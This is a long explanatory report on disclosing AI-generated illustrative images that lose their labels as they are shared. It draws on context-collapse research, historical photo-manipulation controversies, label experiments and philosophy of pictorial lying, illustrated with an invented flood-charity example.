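# Disclosure of AI-generated illustrations that circulate beyond their first context

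## What is a synthetic illustrative image, and what is context collapse?

A synthetic illustrative image is a picture made wholly or largely by generative AI and published to illustrate a subject, not to record an event. Charities use these images in fundraising appeals, news organisations run them beside articles on general topics, and AI companies publish them too. The publisher may well state the picture's origin in a caption. Other people then copy the picture, crop it and post it elsewhere, often without the caption, and it reaches viewers who have no reason to think AI made it.

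Context collapse is media researchers' term for the merging of separate audiences, so that something made for one audience reaches others who lack the setting that explained it. The term predates today's image generators and grew out of work on speeches, home videos and short text posts. It is relevant to AI-generated images because a publisher's disclosure is usually part of the setting, so new audiences may see the image without it. Press ethics, charity practice and law all leave open what publishers should disclose, in what form, and how long they remain responsible after others have shared the image without the disclosure.

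### Pictures that record and pictures that illustrate

A documentary image is one its publisher presents as a record of what was in front of a camera. Maria Gabrielsen Jumbert, a researcher at the Peace Research Institute Oslo, wrote in 2024 that images of humanitarian crises serve both to document events and to move people far away. An honest synthetic illustrative image can move people, but it cannot be evidence that a particular woman stood in a particular street, because it does not record a real scene.

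Several other kinds of picture are easy to confuse with a synthetic illustrative image. A staged photograph is a faithful camera record of a scene that somebody arranged. An edited photograph also begins with a camera, but somebody alters it afterwards. *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026), an audit of four social media platforms, reports that guidelines issued by the European Commission in July 2026 treat cropping, colour adjustment and rescaling as standard edits, whereas removing an object, inserting one or modifying a face can change the meaning or substance of a picture. An edited photograph becomes a synthetic image only after more extensive alteration. A photograph of a real field is still a photograph after software has reduced the noise, but not after someone has added generated water, a generated house and a generated woman, because the field is then a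 minor part of the picture.

A deceptive fake is an image that someone presents in order to make viewers believe something false. It does not have to involve AI. Sekwenz (2026), in *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?*, observes that a political picture may be generated, digitally edited, staged or taken out of context. For example, an unedited photograph of last year's flood can deceive viewers if it is posted as this morning's. EU law uses the term "deep fake" for AI-made or AI-altered image, audio or video that resembles existing things or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. This definition does not mention intent, so it may cover a well-meant illustration.

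Asking separately about a picture's origin, look and use clears up much of the confusion. Origin is whether the picture came from a camera or a generator. Look is whether it is photorealistic, meaning that an ordinary viewer would think it looks like a photograph, whatever its origin. Use is whether the publisher presents it as a record or an illustration. None of these determines the others. A news photograph of a burst dam comes from a camera, is photorealistic and serves as a record. A stock photograph of an actor clutching her head, above an article on migraine, has the same origin and look but serves only as an illustration. A thermal-camera picture of a house fire is a record but does not look like an ordinary photograph. Among generated pictures, a cartoon of a banker over an opinion column will mislead almost nobody, while a photorealistic patient in a health leaflet might mislead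 readers. A website may also present a generated "courtroom sketch" as a record of yesterday's hearing, even though the sketch does not look like a photograph.

Some uses are borderline. Jumbert describes how an Australian law firm and an advertising agency generated pictures from former detainees' statements about offshore detention camps, where journalists could not take photographs. Jumbert calls this a documentary use, which is understandable because the testimony was real, although the pictures themselves recorded nothing.

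An image's origin is fixed and its look varies little from copy to copy, but its use can change when someone reposts an illustration as a record, intentionally or not. Social media labels mostly concern origin. TikTok requires uploaders to disclose "AI-generated" content, YouTube has an "altered or synthetic content" tag, and Meta uses "AI info". *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (2026), a study of how users talk about low-grade AI content, criticises such either-or labels because users also want to know how far a person shaped the image. The labels also leave out whether the pictured event happened, so a viewer who reads "AI info" beside a picture of a flood learns something about the picture but not whether there was a flood.

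### Context collapse, from broadcasting to social media

The idea of context collapse began with radio and television. In *No Sense of Place* (1985), Meyrowitz argued that electronic media had merged social situations that people used to keep apart. One of his examples is Stokely Carmichael, an American civil rights leader of the 1960s, who spoke in one style to black audiences and in another to white ones. On the air, he had to address both at once. No neutral style existed, and he alienated white listeners by keeping the style that suited black ones.

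The researcher danah boyd applied the idea to the internet. In a 2008 dissertation on American teenagers, *Taken Out of Context*, boyd listed "collapsed contexts" among the dynamics of social network sites. *Social Network Sites as Networked Publics* (boyd, 2010) tied them to four properties of digital material: it persists, people can duplicate it, it can reach a very large public, and search engines can find it. The chapter contrasts online collisions with a wedding that brings together groups who do not normally meet, where everyone can see who is there and the hosts often script the event to keep people comfortable. Online, a speaker may not know that a second audience exists, and so cannot adjust to it.

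The anthropologist Michael Wesch had meanwhile given the phrase its present form in a July 2008 blog post titled *Context Collapse*. *YouTube and You* (Wesch, 2009) describes the 18 months he and 15 student assistants spent among people who film themselves alone in front of a webcam and address nobody in particular. Many of the team made such videos themselves. Beginners often reported sitting in front of the camera for hours, trying to decide what to say. Wesch wrote that the problem was "not lack of context" but countless contexts at once, since the recording might turn up anywhere, at any time.

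Marwick and boyd (2010), in *I tweet honestly, I tweet passionately*, used "context collapse" for the way Twitter flattens multiple audiences into one. They asked Twitter users whom they imagined as their readers, and 181 people sent 226 responses. Some wrote for friends, some for fans, some for an ideal reader much like themselves, and some insisted they wrote for nobody. Marwick and boyd did not seek a representative sample, so the answers show the range of imagined audiences but not how common each one is. They point out that the actual readers may be quite different people. Anyone could read a public account, but few people read most posts, and the writer usually could not tell who they were.

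All of this work concerns people presenting themselves. Carmichael risked sounding false to half the listeners, and the Twitter users worried about mothers and employers. A charity that publishes a generated picture runs a different risk, that viewers will mistake what kind of image it is. But in both cases, the actual audience differs from the intended one.

### From merged audiences to a missing caption

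A picture can undergo context collapse even with its caption still attached. Someone may forward a link to an appeal page to a reader who doesn't know the caption's language, or who takes "illustration" to mean any picture on a page. That reader has the complete message, but it was written for a different audience. In *identity*, a later discussion of teenagers online, boyd describes an everyday case in which adults look at a photograph a teenager has posted and believe they understand it, without considering the context the teenager had imagined.

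Separating a picture from its caption is different because it changes the message itself. It can happen within a single audience, as when one of the charity's own donors saves the picture to a folder and finds it a year later.

Merging makes tearing much more likely, however, because it puts the picture in front of people who have their own purposes for it. Someone who wants to show friends what a flood is like has no use for a line about a fundraising appeal and copies only the picture. Web pages make this easier because the picture is one file and the caption is separate text. As boyd notes, networks spread material by copying it, and the copies may differ from the source in ways that people do not easily notice. Marwick and boyd found that users often altered the plain-text messages they reposted, sometimes dropped any reference to the original author, and pasted posts into emails and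 other channels. Unlike those messages, which kept some of their own words, a reposted picture may keep nothing that indicates where it came from.

Label loss is the general name for the separation of a picture from its disclosure, either in a copy or in the viewer's memory. Loss in memory can happen without any copying, as when a donor reads the caption on Monday and by Friday remembers the woman and the water but not the disclosure.

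### Where a disclosure can sit

From here on, "label" means a disclosure of AI origin that a person can perceive without tools. A machine-readable mark is a signal of AI origin that software can read. Publishers, platforms and AI companies can place a disclosure in any of seven positions.

| Position | Who can perceive it |
|---|---|
| Article text | People who read far enough to reach the sentence |
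| Caption | People who see the picture on its page and read the line beside it |
| Credit | People who look for the small line that names the maker or supplier |
| On-image label, part of the picture's own pixels | Anyone who sees a copy that still includes that part of the frame |
| Platform label | Users of that platform, in the versions of the app or site that display it |
| Metadata | Software that reads the file's attached data, and people who use such software |
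| Invisible watermark | Detection software built for that watermark |

The first three positions depend on the page, so they are lost when someone copies the picture. The on-image label stays with the picture unless someone crops or retouches it out. A platform label may be added because the uploader declares the picture as AI-made or because the platform detects that it is. Platform labels can also be shown inconsistently. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite a 2025 audit by the research group AI Forensics, which found that Instagram's AI labels did not appear on the web version of the site.

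The best-known metadata scheme is Content Credentials, which attaches signed information about a file's origin and edits. It follows the standard of an industry body, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). An invisible watermark is a pattern in the picture itself that people do not notice. The draft EU code of practice that Sekwenz analyses generally requires both, so that one can serve as a backup for the other. Neither helps an ordinary viewer until a platform or another program reads it and shows a visible label, and Rijsbosch and colleagues found that platforms commonly remove these signals after upload.

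Responsibility for disclosure is also divided. The EU AI Act distinguishes the provider, which develops an AI system and places it on the market, from the deployer, which uses one professionally. Broadly, the provider can build in metadata and watermarks, and the deployer writes the caption.

### The flood picture

This report uses an invented case as a common example. A charity is raising money for flood relief and does not want to show the face of anyone it helps, so it generates a photorealistic picture of a woman standing waist-deep in brown water in a village street, holding a cooking pot above the surface. The caption on the appeal page reads "Illustration made with AI. This woman is not a real person." The file carries Content Credentials, but the image itself has no visible label. Jumbert reports a similar real case, in which A Drop in the Ocean, a Norwegian organisation, used a generated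 picture of a refugee girl in a fundraising post and stated in a notice that it did so to protect real children.

A visitor to the appeal page who reads the caption knows the picture's origin and its use, and knows who published it and why.

The charity then posts the picture on social media with a link to the appeal. It mentions AI in the last line of the post, which the app hides until the reader taps "more". The platform may or may not read the credentials and add its own label. A follower who scrolls past sees that the charity is asking for money after a flood, and probably assumes the woman is one of the people it helps.

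A supporter takes a screenshot, crops it to the picture and sends it to a family group chat with the words "look what they're going through". The screenshot is a new file without the original metadata, though an invisible watermark might survive in the pixels. The relatives know who sent the picture and roughly what it is about, but not that a charity published it or that it is AI-generated.

One of them runs a local news blog. A river has burst its banks in the next district, and the blogger, who has no photographs, publishes the screenshot above the story with a new caption: "A villager wades to safety on Tuesday." Nobody in the chain intended to deceive the blog's readers, but they are worse off than the relatives because the false caption presents the illustration as a record of a real event.

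Months later, a student searches for pictures of the flood and finds the image of the woman with the pot among real photographs, with the blog given as its source. Some neighbouring results carry AI labels and this one does not, which may make it look more genuine. Researchers use the term "implied authenticity effect" for this possible tendency to judge unlabelled pictures more authentic because others carry labels. If someone then exposes the picture as generated, an official who neglected the flood defences can claim that the real photographs are fake too. Writers on disinformation use the term "liar's dividend" for the advantage a wrongdoer gains from being able to dismiss real evidence as fake.

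The charity should have had in mind those viewers who belong to its reasonably foreseeable audience, the people a publisher ought to anticipate will see a picture, including some it did not aim at. This audience is larger than the mailing list but smaller than everyone with an internet connection. A charity that asks its supporters to share an appeal can foresee that it will reach the family chat. It is harder to say whether the charity should have anticipated the blogger, who published a picture without checking where it came from.

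## What did staged and altered photographs show about disclosure?

Photographers and editors argued about disclosure long before image generators existed, because people can also stage, alter or recaption a photograph. The best-known disputes differ in what someone changed, what the publisher told readers and where, and what happened as the picture spread. In one of the earliest, a news agency took a picture from another organisation's files and published it as a record of a current disaster, much as the blogger did in the flood example.

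### The steer's skull

In May 1936 Arthur Rothstein found a steer's skull on cracked earth in South Dakota while photographing the American West for the Resettlement Administration, a US government agency that helped poor farmers. *Oral History Interview with Arthur Rothstein* (Doud, 1964) records his account of what followed. He spent much of the day photographing the skull on bare earth, on grass and near a cactus as an exercise in texture and light, and sent all the pictures to Washington. The agency let press editors take what they liked from its files. Max Hill, a picture editor at the Associated Press, chose one of the skull pictures and distributed it as an example of the drought, which had become serious only after Rothstein took the picture. Bronx Documentary Center's *Arthur Rothstein* dates the release to August. Rothstein did not write the caption, as Museum of Fine Arts, Houston's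 *Skull, Badlands, South Dakota* also notes.

Rothstein had not hidden that he moved the skull. The museum counts five skull pictures, and anyone who compared them could see the change of setting. But the other four stayed in Washington when the Associated Press sent out one on its own. Written captions would not have helped much. Rothstein told Doud that many captions in the files were "very scanty", because photographers pieced them together from notes after a trip. He compared the agency's use of his picture to taking a few words out of a quotation and giving them a different meaning.

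The Fargo Forum, a North Dakota newspaper opposed to President Roosevelt, put the picture on its front page, called it a fake, and got copies of the paper onto the president's train for reporters to read. According to Museum of Hoaxes' *The Perambulating Skull*, the Forum denied there had been any drought and called the skull "a movable prop". Reporters then found the other pictures, and cartoonists drew Rothstein carrying a skull around the country. Rothstein said he had moved it no more than ten feet, but the Bronx Documentary Center says he photographed it at several locations.

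The drought was real whichever account is right, but the picture was bad evidence for it, and people who wanted to deny the drought attacked the picture. This is close to the liar's dividend, except that the critics had a fair point about the picture.

### Two altered magazine covers

The February 1982 cover of National Geographic showed camel riders in front of the pyramids at Giza. *How We Spot Altered Pictures* (Goldberg, 2016), the magazine's own later account, explains that staff altered the horizontal original to fit the upright cover, which brought the pyramids closer together. The magazine did not tell its readers about the change. The Museum of Hoaxes' *The Case of the Moving Pyramids* suggests that it might have gone unnoticed if the photographer, Gordon Gahan, had not complained.

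The editor, Wilbur Garrett, defended the change in 1984 by saying it was as if the photographer had been "retroactively moved a few feet to one side", according to The New York Times, as quoted in Bronx Documentary Center's *Gordon Gahan*. But a photographer who had really moved would have recorded whatever the scene looked like from there, whereas the magazine invented a view to suit a page. Goldberg, who was editor by 2016, called the outcry deserved. The magazine now asks photographers for raw files, the unprocessed data from the camera's sensor, to check their pictures.

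It is still easy to reason as Garrett did. For *Unspectacular Feed*, LeeYouk (2026) interviewed a producer of financial content for Instagram who used generative AI to extend magazine pictures to fit a layout. The producer considered the edits minor and had not disclosed them, and worried that an AI label would make viewers assume the whole post was generated.

Time magazine credited its June 1994 cover picture of O. J. Simpson, the former American football player charged with two murders, as a "photo illustration", but few people who saw the picture would have noticed the credit. Time had asked Matt Mahurin, a freelance artist, to make the cover from a mug shot released by Los Angeles police. Mahurin darkened Simpson's skin and stubble, blurred the contours of his face and lightened the background, according to The Seattle Times' *Time Magazine Draws Fire For 'Manipulated' O.J. Cover* (1994).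 The Moscow Times' *Time Magazine's O.J.* reported that he also shrank the police identification numbers, and that the credit appeared in small type on the contents page.

Time's *To Our Readers* (1994), a letter from the editor published a week later, conceded that the alteration was "not immediately apparent". Readers could discover it only inside the magazine, from the credit on the contents page or from the untouched police picture that opened the article. But a cover is meant to reach people who have not opened the magazine. Time could foresee that passers-by would see it on newsstands and that other news outlets might reproduce it alone. The cover therefore had an audience without a disclosure even before anyone copied it.

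Many people learned of the alteration because Newsweek ran the same mug shot unaltered that week. Bronx Documentary Center's *OJ* says shoppers saw the two covers side by side. Merrill McLoughlin, co-editor of U.S. News & World Report, said the public would probably have believed Time's version if it had appeared alone. Newsweek's editor, Richard Smith, complained that Time had not changed the picture enough for people to recognise it as an illustration. Time then quietly replaced the newsstand copies with the unaltered image.

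A cover credit disclosing that an artist had changed Simpson's face would have answered Smith's complaint. It would not have answered the more serious one, because disclosing the change does not justify it. Sheila Stainback of the National Association of Black Journalists asked why Simpson had to be darker, and said the change played into a "menacing-black-male portrayal". Time's editor denied any racial intent and said Mahurin had turned a common mug shot into art.

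Labelling can help more when the main complaint is that readers mistook what they saw. In 2005 Newsweek put Martha Stewart's head on a model's body for a cover. The Digital Journalist argued that a conspicuous "photo illustration" label would easily have prevented the row. That is plausible, because readers mainly complained that they had mistaken the body for Stewart's.

### Composites sent out as news

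On 31 March 2003 the Los Angeles Times ran a front-page photograph of a British soldier gesturing to Iraqi civilians near Basra. Brian Walski, a staff photographer, had combined two frames taken moments apart to strengthen the composition, and told nobody. Other newspapers in the group also ran the picture, and an employee at one of them, the Hartford Courant, noticed that some people in the background appeared twice. The Los Angeles Times dismissed Walski and explained the alteration in an editor's note.

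In August 2006, Adnan Hajj, a Lebanese freelance photographer, supplied Reuters with a picture of smoke over Beirut after an Israeli air strike. He had used editing software to copy parts of the smoke, which made it look thicker and darker. Reuters did not know about the change, so it gave its customers no warning. Bloggers spotted the repeating pattern, and Reuters withdrew the picture. Reuters then found that Hajj had also added flares to a photograph of an Israeli jet. It stopped working with him and removed all 920 of his pictures from its database. Hajj said he had only been trying to clean dust marks off the smoke picture.

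Much of what these pictures showed was true. A soldier did gesture to civilians, and smoke did rise over Beirut. But honest captions would not have made the pictures acceptable, because no newspaper wants a front-page war photograph labelled as the photographer's assembly. News organisations generally forbid such alterations instead of asking for labels. A New York Times memo to freelancers, which Photocritic International reproduced, barred altered pictures except photo illustrations that an editor had approved in advance and the photographer had fully disclosed in the caption information.

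Corrections could reach some of the people who saw these pictures. Reuters knew which newsrooms subscribed to its service and could tell them to stop using the image, and the Los Angeles Times could print a note for roughly the same readers. Neither could reach someone who had cut out the picture or emailed it to a friend. The flood charity is in a similar position. It can write to a newspaper that licensed its picture, but it doesn't know which family chats the picture was shared in.

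### Makers who disclosed late on purpose

In two later cases, the creators deliberately did not disclose how they had made their images. In 2021 Jonas Bendiksen, a member of the photographers' agency Magnum, published *The Book of Veles*, about a town in North Macedonia known for producing fake news. He photographed real places there, added computer-generated people, and used an early text generator to write the accompanying essay. He wanted to find out whether others in his profession would notice. Visa pour l'Image, a leading photojournalism festival, screened the work that September without noticing the deception. Bendiksen resorted to accusing himself through a fake social media account before a British filmmaker worked out what he had done. He then explained it in an interview on Magnum's website.

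In March 2023, an AI-generated picture of two women in the style of a 1940s portrait won a category of the open competition at the Sony World Photography Awards. Boris Eldagsen, the German artist who entered it, refused the prize at the ceremony in April. He said that AI images and photographs should not compete with each other, and that he had entered to see whether competitions were ready for AI images. The organisers replied that he had told them about the use of AI before they announced the winner. Even if he had, telling the organisers did not inform the people who saw the winning picture in the press that March.

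Both makers eventually disclosed what they had done, and the publicity helped attach the explanation to the pictures. News reports about the refused prize could hardly show Eldagsen's picture without mentioning AI. But this depended on fame, and a late disclosure by a small charity would not make the news. Even Bendiksen could not add an explanation to books that people had already bought. His experiment also suggests that viewers need a label, since it fooled festival staff and photojournalists, who are much better placed than most people to notice a false picture.

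### Do readers notice the words "photo illustration"?

When Time defended itself, it assumed that a reader who found the credit would understand it. The phrase is less clear than editors may think. In the trade it usually means what Time's letter described, a work in another medium based on a photograph. But a reader could reasonably take it to mean any photograph that illustrates an article, such as an unaltered stock picture of an actor pretending to have a migraine. The phrase is worse for a wholly generated picture, because there may be no underlying photograph.

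Researchers have studied editors more than readers in work on the credit. In *Is Seeing Believing?*, Fahmy, Fosdick and Johnson (2005) surveyed members of the American Society of Magazine Editors in September 2003 and received 210 replies from 765 delivered emails. Respondents rated several ways of informing readers from 0 (extremely negative) to 10 (extremely positive).

| Way of informing readers | Mean rating |
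|---|---|
| The words "photo illustration" beside altered pictures only | 6.46 |
| No indication, only the publication's reputation | 6.27 |
| An icon on altered pictures | 4.82 |
| "Photation marks", like quotation marks, around unaltered pictures | 4.69 |
| An icon on unaltered pictures | 4.40 |

Individual answers varied widely, so editors liked the credit about as much as they liked saying nothing. Only 7% worked at news or finance magazines, and most edited text rather than pictures, so news picture editors might answer differently. The survey could not show what readers understood. Fahmy and colleagues cite a 2001 study by Huang in which readers expected the media to tell them about digital alteration, but that expectation does not show whether readers saw such notices.

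The editors' preferred system also requires readers to treat a picture without a credit as genuine, because publishers credit only altered pictures. That can work within a single magazine whose habits readers know. Once a picture leaves the magazine, readers can't tell by looking whether it has lost its credit or never needed one.

A more recent experiment, using different wording, tested whether readers take in a line under a news picture. In *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 UK adults the same article about protests in California. Each person saw either the original agency photograph or a closely matched AI image, with or without a line beneath it. The line under the photograph credited the agency and the photographer, while the line under the AI image labelled it AI-generated and named the software. The researchers later asked participants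 whether the image had been AI-generated.

| What participants saw | Share who said the image was AI-generated |
|---|---|
| Photograph without a credit | 47.2% |
| Photograph with a credit | 42.9% |
| AI image without a label | 45.8% |
| AI image with a label | 51.6% |

The label raised the share of people who recognised the image as AI-generated by only about six percentage points, and nearly half of those shown the label still answered wrongly. People spent over 90 seconds on the page on average, so they had time to read it. Participants could not answer "unsure" and were asked only after they had left the article, so the figures mix people who never noticed the label with people who forgot it or guessed. The experiment also used only one picture. Still, a vaguer credit on another page probably has even less effect than this plain statement directly under the image.

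Blunt wording can change how people judge an image when they see the label. *This photograph has been altered* tested a label called the Picture-O-Meter on 2,440 participants. Those who saw an image marked "Altered" rated it less credible than those who saw it marked "Un-altered" or without a label. Neither experiment tested what readers think "photo illustration" means, so the case for the phrase is based mostly on editors' habits.

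### Arranging, altering and illustrating

Editors distinguish between arranging a scene, altering a record and illustrating an idea. Fahmy and colleagues describe a 1995 survey by Reaves in which visual editors tolerated the same computer alteration least in a breaking-news photograph, more in a feature photograph and most in a photo illustration. If the public judged the same way, critics would condemn altered records and mostly excuse staged scenes and illustrations.

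| Case | What the maker did | Disclosure to the first viewers | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rothstein, 1936 | Arranged a scene | None with the published picture | Fake evidence of drought |
| National Geographic, 1982 | Altered a record | None | False view of a real place |
| Time, 1994 | Altered a record to illustrate an idea | Contents page and inside story | Hidden alteration; racial prejudice |
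| Walski, 2003 | Altered a record | None | Composite sold as news |
| Hajj, 2006 | Altered a record | None | Exaggerated damage |
| Bendiksen, 2021 | Mixed photographs with generated people | None until September | Deliberate deception |
| Eldagsen, 2023 | Generated a picture to make a point | None to the public until April | Not a photograph |

The altered records fit this pattern well, but staging does not. The Moscow Times recalled that in 1993 Time published photographs that supposedly showed child prostitutes in Russia, and later apologised because they had been staged. Gahan also reportedly paid the camel riders to cross the frame repeatedly, but the Bronx Documentary Center notes that people discuss this much less than the moved pyramids. The difference seems to be what each picture was supposed to prove. The riders did pass in front of the pyramids, even if they were paid to, whereas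 a staged picture of child prostitution is not evidence of the crime it appears to show.

Calling a picture an illustration did not protect Time from controversy either. Mahurin had made a cover of Kim Il Sung in the same genre two weeks before the Simpson one, but The Moscow Times left it out of its list of the magazine's recent picture controversies. The Simpson cover used a news photograph that people already knew, and changed it too little for them to see that it was no longer a news photograph.

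The condemned pictures mainly share one feature: viewers took them as records of something they did not record, and found no correction where they were looking. This also explains a milder case. In 2017 National Geographic's website published a picture of the phases of an eclipse over a mountain range. The caption called it a "compilation image", and the site later added that it combined two photographs. Poynter (2017) rejected comparisons with the pyramids picture and did not consider it an egregious fake. The original caption needed improving, but it gave readers some disclosure from the start.

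An illustration can mislead even viewers who know it is not a record of an event. Time's 2018 cover on US border policy showed a crying two-year-old from Honduras, cut out of a news photograph, opposite President Trump. University of Arkansas teaching material includes the question of whether all viewers understand that the cover combines more than one image. Viewers who do understand this may still conclude that border officials had taken the girl from her mother, which her father denied. A label reading "composite" would not correct that impression.

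Somebody exposed each of these cases, so they are weak evidence of how often such pictures pass unnoticed. How they were exposed also matters for generated images. Gahan knew what his own photograph had looked like, the Hartford Courant employee and the bloggers saw repeated details, and shoppers could compare Time with Newsweek. The flood charity's picture has no original to compare it with, and a good generator need not leave visible repetitions. Viewers therefore depend more on what the charity tells them than Time's readers did on what the magazine told them.

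## When does an illustrative picture deceive?

Critics called Time's cover and the Beirut smoke picture deceptive, although neither contained a sentence that anyone could show to be false. Some philosophers have approached this problem by asking why photographs are good evidence, and others by asking what people claim when they publish one.

### Why photographs are good evidence

In *Transparent Pictures* (1984), the philosopher Kendall Walton argued that photographs are transparent, meaning that people literally see through them to whatever was in front of the camera. Rini (2020), in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop*, illustrates the idea with Looty, a Pekingese that belonged to Queen Victoria. An artist painted Looty in 1861, and a photographer took her picture in 1865. On Walton's view, people who look at the photograph today see the dog across time, much as a telescope lets people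 see across space, while those who look at the painting see only the painter's interpretation of her.

Many philosophers find it odd to say that anyone can still see a long-dead dog in a photograph. Cohen and Meskin reject the claim in *Photographs Are Not Transparent*, but they share the intuition behind it, that photographs connect people to the world more firmly than drawings do. They argue that a photograph carries information about how a thing looked but, unlike ordinary seeing, not about where it is in relation to the viewer.

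The philosopher Gregory Currie holds the more modest view that photographs are traces of their subjects, as footprints are. Atencia-Linares and Artiga (2022), in *Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves*, compare the traditional idea to inferring fire from smoke. A camera responds to the scene, not to the photographer's opinion of it, so if a street had been dry, the photograph would have shown it dry. Walden (2005), in *Objectivity in photography*, adds that viewers know photographs are produced in this objective way, and that knowing this helps justify their belief in what they see.

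None of this applies to the charity's flood picture. Nobody can see the woman through it, because she never existed. It isn't a trace of the flood either, since the generator followed the charity's prompt and would have produced the same picture if there had been no flood. Developers train generators on photographs of real women and real rivers, but nobody can work back from the finished picture to any one of them. A viewer who takes the picture for a photograph will reasonably trust it as one, but would not trust a cartoon of the same woman in that way.

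The charity's picture is closer to a painting than to a photograph. The philosopher Dan Cavedon-Taylor argues that a painting supports belief only in the way testimony does, because the viewer has to trust the painter's skill and honesty. Rini describes being puzzled by an 1857 painting of a temple in Sicily and later learning from a photograph that the painter's view was impossible. But a painter decides nearly everything in a painting, whereas a generated picture may contain details that nobody chose, such as a bracelet or a high-water mark on a wall. Such details can be useful evidence in a photograph because, as Habgood-Coote (2023) points out in *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse*, a camera also records what the photographer failed to notice. They are not evidence of anything in the charity's picture, and nobody at the charity vouches for them.

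### Lying, misleading and honest mistakes

On 9 August 1997, the British newspaper The Mirror printed an edited photograph on its front page in which Diana, Princess of Wales, and Dodi Fayed seemed about to kiss. In the original, Fayed was facing another way. The philosopher Emanuel Viebahn uses this case in *How pictures can lie* (Oxford University Press, 2019) to argue that people can lie with pictures. Prominent accounts of lying rule this out because they require the liar to say something, and saying something seems to require words.

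Viebahn's main argument is about deniability. Suppose Anne asks Bert whether he is going to a party on Saturday. Bert plans to go after work but doesn't want Anne to know. Answering "I'm not going" would be a lie, but answering "I have to work late" would only mislead her, and when she found out, he could truthfully reply that he never said he wasn't going. By printing the picture, however, the Mirror claimed that the couple were facing each other, and it could not honestly deny having done so.

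Viebahn defines lying as intentionally committing oneself to something one believes to be false, with or without words. Misleading someone means creating a false impression without that commitment. Even an unedited photograph can mislead, for example if an editor uses a picture of two people facing each other to suggest that they were talking when they were not.

Both of these are insincere, so neither covers a publisher who meant no harm. Harris (2022), in *Real Fakes*, uses "deceptive" more broadly, for fakes that lead people to form false beliefs, whatever the maker intended. Rini reports a likely example from May 2018, when the Flemish Socialist Party posted a fabricated video in which Donald Trump appeared to urge Belgium to withdraw from environmental treaties. The party later said it had wanted to provoke a conversation, not fool anyone, but some commenters seem to have thought the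 video was real. If the party was sincere, it deceived them unintentionally, though it may still have been careless, since it could have foreseen the mistake.

### The flood picture with a caption, a credit or no label

The charity neither lies nor misleads anyone about the woman when it uses the caption "Illustration made with AI. This woman is not a real person", because it explicitly denies what readers might otherwise have thought it was claiming. Some readers will miss the caption, as the experiment by Adena and colleagues suggests, and will form a false belief that the charity tried to prevent.

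Even with the caption, readers can reasonably assume that the picture shows roughly what the flood is like. If the real water only reached people's ankles, and staff asked the generator for waist-deep water to raise more money, the charity would mislead its donors about the flood even though the caption was accurate.

Suppose the charity replaces the caption with "Image: AI" in small grey type at the foot of the page. If it hopes that nobody will look there, it is misleading its readers. Like Bert, it has kept some deniability, because it can answer a complaint by pointing to the credit. Someone might object that the charity is lying, since a newspaper could not escape that charge by printing "montage" on page 30. That objection is strong where the page as a whole plainly presents the woman as real. But if the credit is small only because a web designer made all credits small, the charity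 has deceived some readers without intending to, although a quick look at its own page would have revealed the problem.

Without a label, the answer depends on what the charity is claiming by using the picture, which is harder to establish than what a sentence claims. A publisher that puts a stock photograph above an article on migraine is not claiming that the actor is ill, but readers of an appeal for victims of a particular flood expect to see that flood. If the text beside the picture names the woman and describes her losses as fact, and the staff know she is invented, the charity is lying. If the text only asks for help for flooded villages, staff could argue that they never claimed she was one of the villagers. That argument is weak when the picture is photorealistic and nothing on the page suggests it is an illustration, though it is not as hopeless as The Mirror's would have been.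 If a supplier had sold the picture to the charity as a photograph, the staff would have believed their own claim and would not be lying.

Any of these pages could leave a reader with the same false belief. Whether the charity lied, misled or blundered depends on facts about its staff that the reader cannot see. That distinction matters for blame, but it is a poor basis for a labelling rule because outsiders can check where a credit appears much more easily than why someone put it there.

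### Is a repost a new claim?

People who share a false post often deny having claimed anything. When an interviewer challenged Donald Trump for retweeting made-up crime statistics, he answered, "All it was is a retweet. It wasn't from me" (*Sharing bullshit on social media*, Cardiff University).

Marsili (2021), in *Retweeting*, examines whether that excuse can ever be a good one. Readers usually take a retweet as an endorsement, meaning that the person who retweets a post agrees with it and in effect asserts it again. This is why journalists write "a retweet is not an endorsement" in their profiles. That such disclaimers work is evidence against the view that retweeting a post is endorsing it. Nobody can sensibly say "I agree that peas are legumes, but I don't mean that I believe it", whereas someone can retweet a claim and then explain without contradiction that they only wanted to start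 a discussion. Prindle Institute's *Retweets, Endorsements, and Indirect Speech Acts* gives a simpler example: a person who retweets someone else's promise to clean a house has not promised to clean anything.

Marsili concludes that a retweet is an unusual kind of quotation, in which the user points to the original post instead of reproducing it. Scott (2021), in *The pragmatics of rebroadcasting content on Twitter*, similarly describes retweeting as showing followers something and attributing it to someone else. Frigerio (2023), in *Sharing*, argues that sharing need not be a communicative act, and compares the responsibilities of sharers to those of people who copy and distribute material.

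These accounts largely agree on the simplest case. A follower who presses the share button under the charity's post makes no new assertion about the woman. The charity's name and text stay on the post, even if the app hides some of the text.

Marsili's argument doesn't cover the supporter's screenshot, because it is limited to reposts made with a platform's own function and without comment or irony. Cropping the picture removes the charity's name, so the relatives can attribute it only to the supporter, and "look what they're going through" is the supporter's own statement. The blogger's caption, "A villager wades to safety on Tuesday", is an even clearer case of a new assertion because it adds a day and an event that the charity never mentioned.

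If the charity published a clear caption, the relatives' false belief starts with the supporter. On Viebahn's definition, the supporter lied if they read the caption and cropped it out so that the relatives would pity the person shown as a real victim, but was sincerely mistaken if they never read it. The blogger was sincere too. But Rini notes that people who give testimony imply that they are competent as well as sincere, and the blogger had no good reason to think that the picture showed Tuesday's flood.

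If the charity published the picture without a label and wanted people to think the woman was real, the blame falls on the charity as the source of the falsehood, however many people repeat it. A supporter who innocently forwards the picture is in a similar position to President Nixon's aides, who assured the public in 1974 that he had known nothing of the Watergate cover-up. Rini describes the aides as links in a chain of testimony that began with Nixon. Many of his loyal supporters felt betrayed when a recording exposed him.

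When somebody leaves off a clear label, responsibility for the false claim shifts towards that person, although the charity may still have had a duty to make the label harder to lose. That person often has little to lose. Marsili links the dangers of retweeting to how little it risks a person's reputation and how little thought and effort it takes, and Marsili (2025), in *How online misinformation works*, adds that many online sources are anonymous and unaccountable. A charity may lose its income if donors stop trusting it, while a supporter who shares the picture without its label will probably just have to apologise.

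### How fakes weaken genuine pictures

A fake can harm more people than those who believe it. Don Fallis, a philosopher at Northeastern University, argues that fakes reduce the information that genuine recordings carry. As Harris explains, Fallis compares fakes to harmless king snakes whose colours resemble those of venomous coral snakes. Where king snakes are common, a predator learns less from seeing the colours, even though the coral snakes have not changed.

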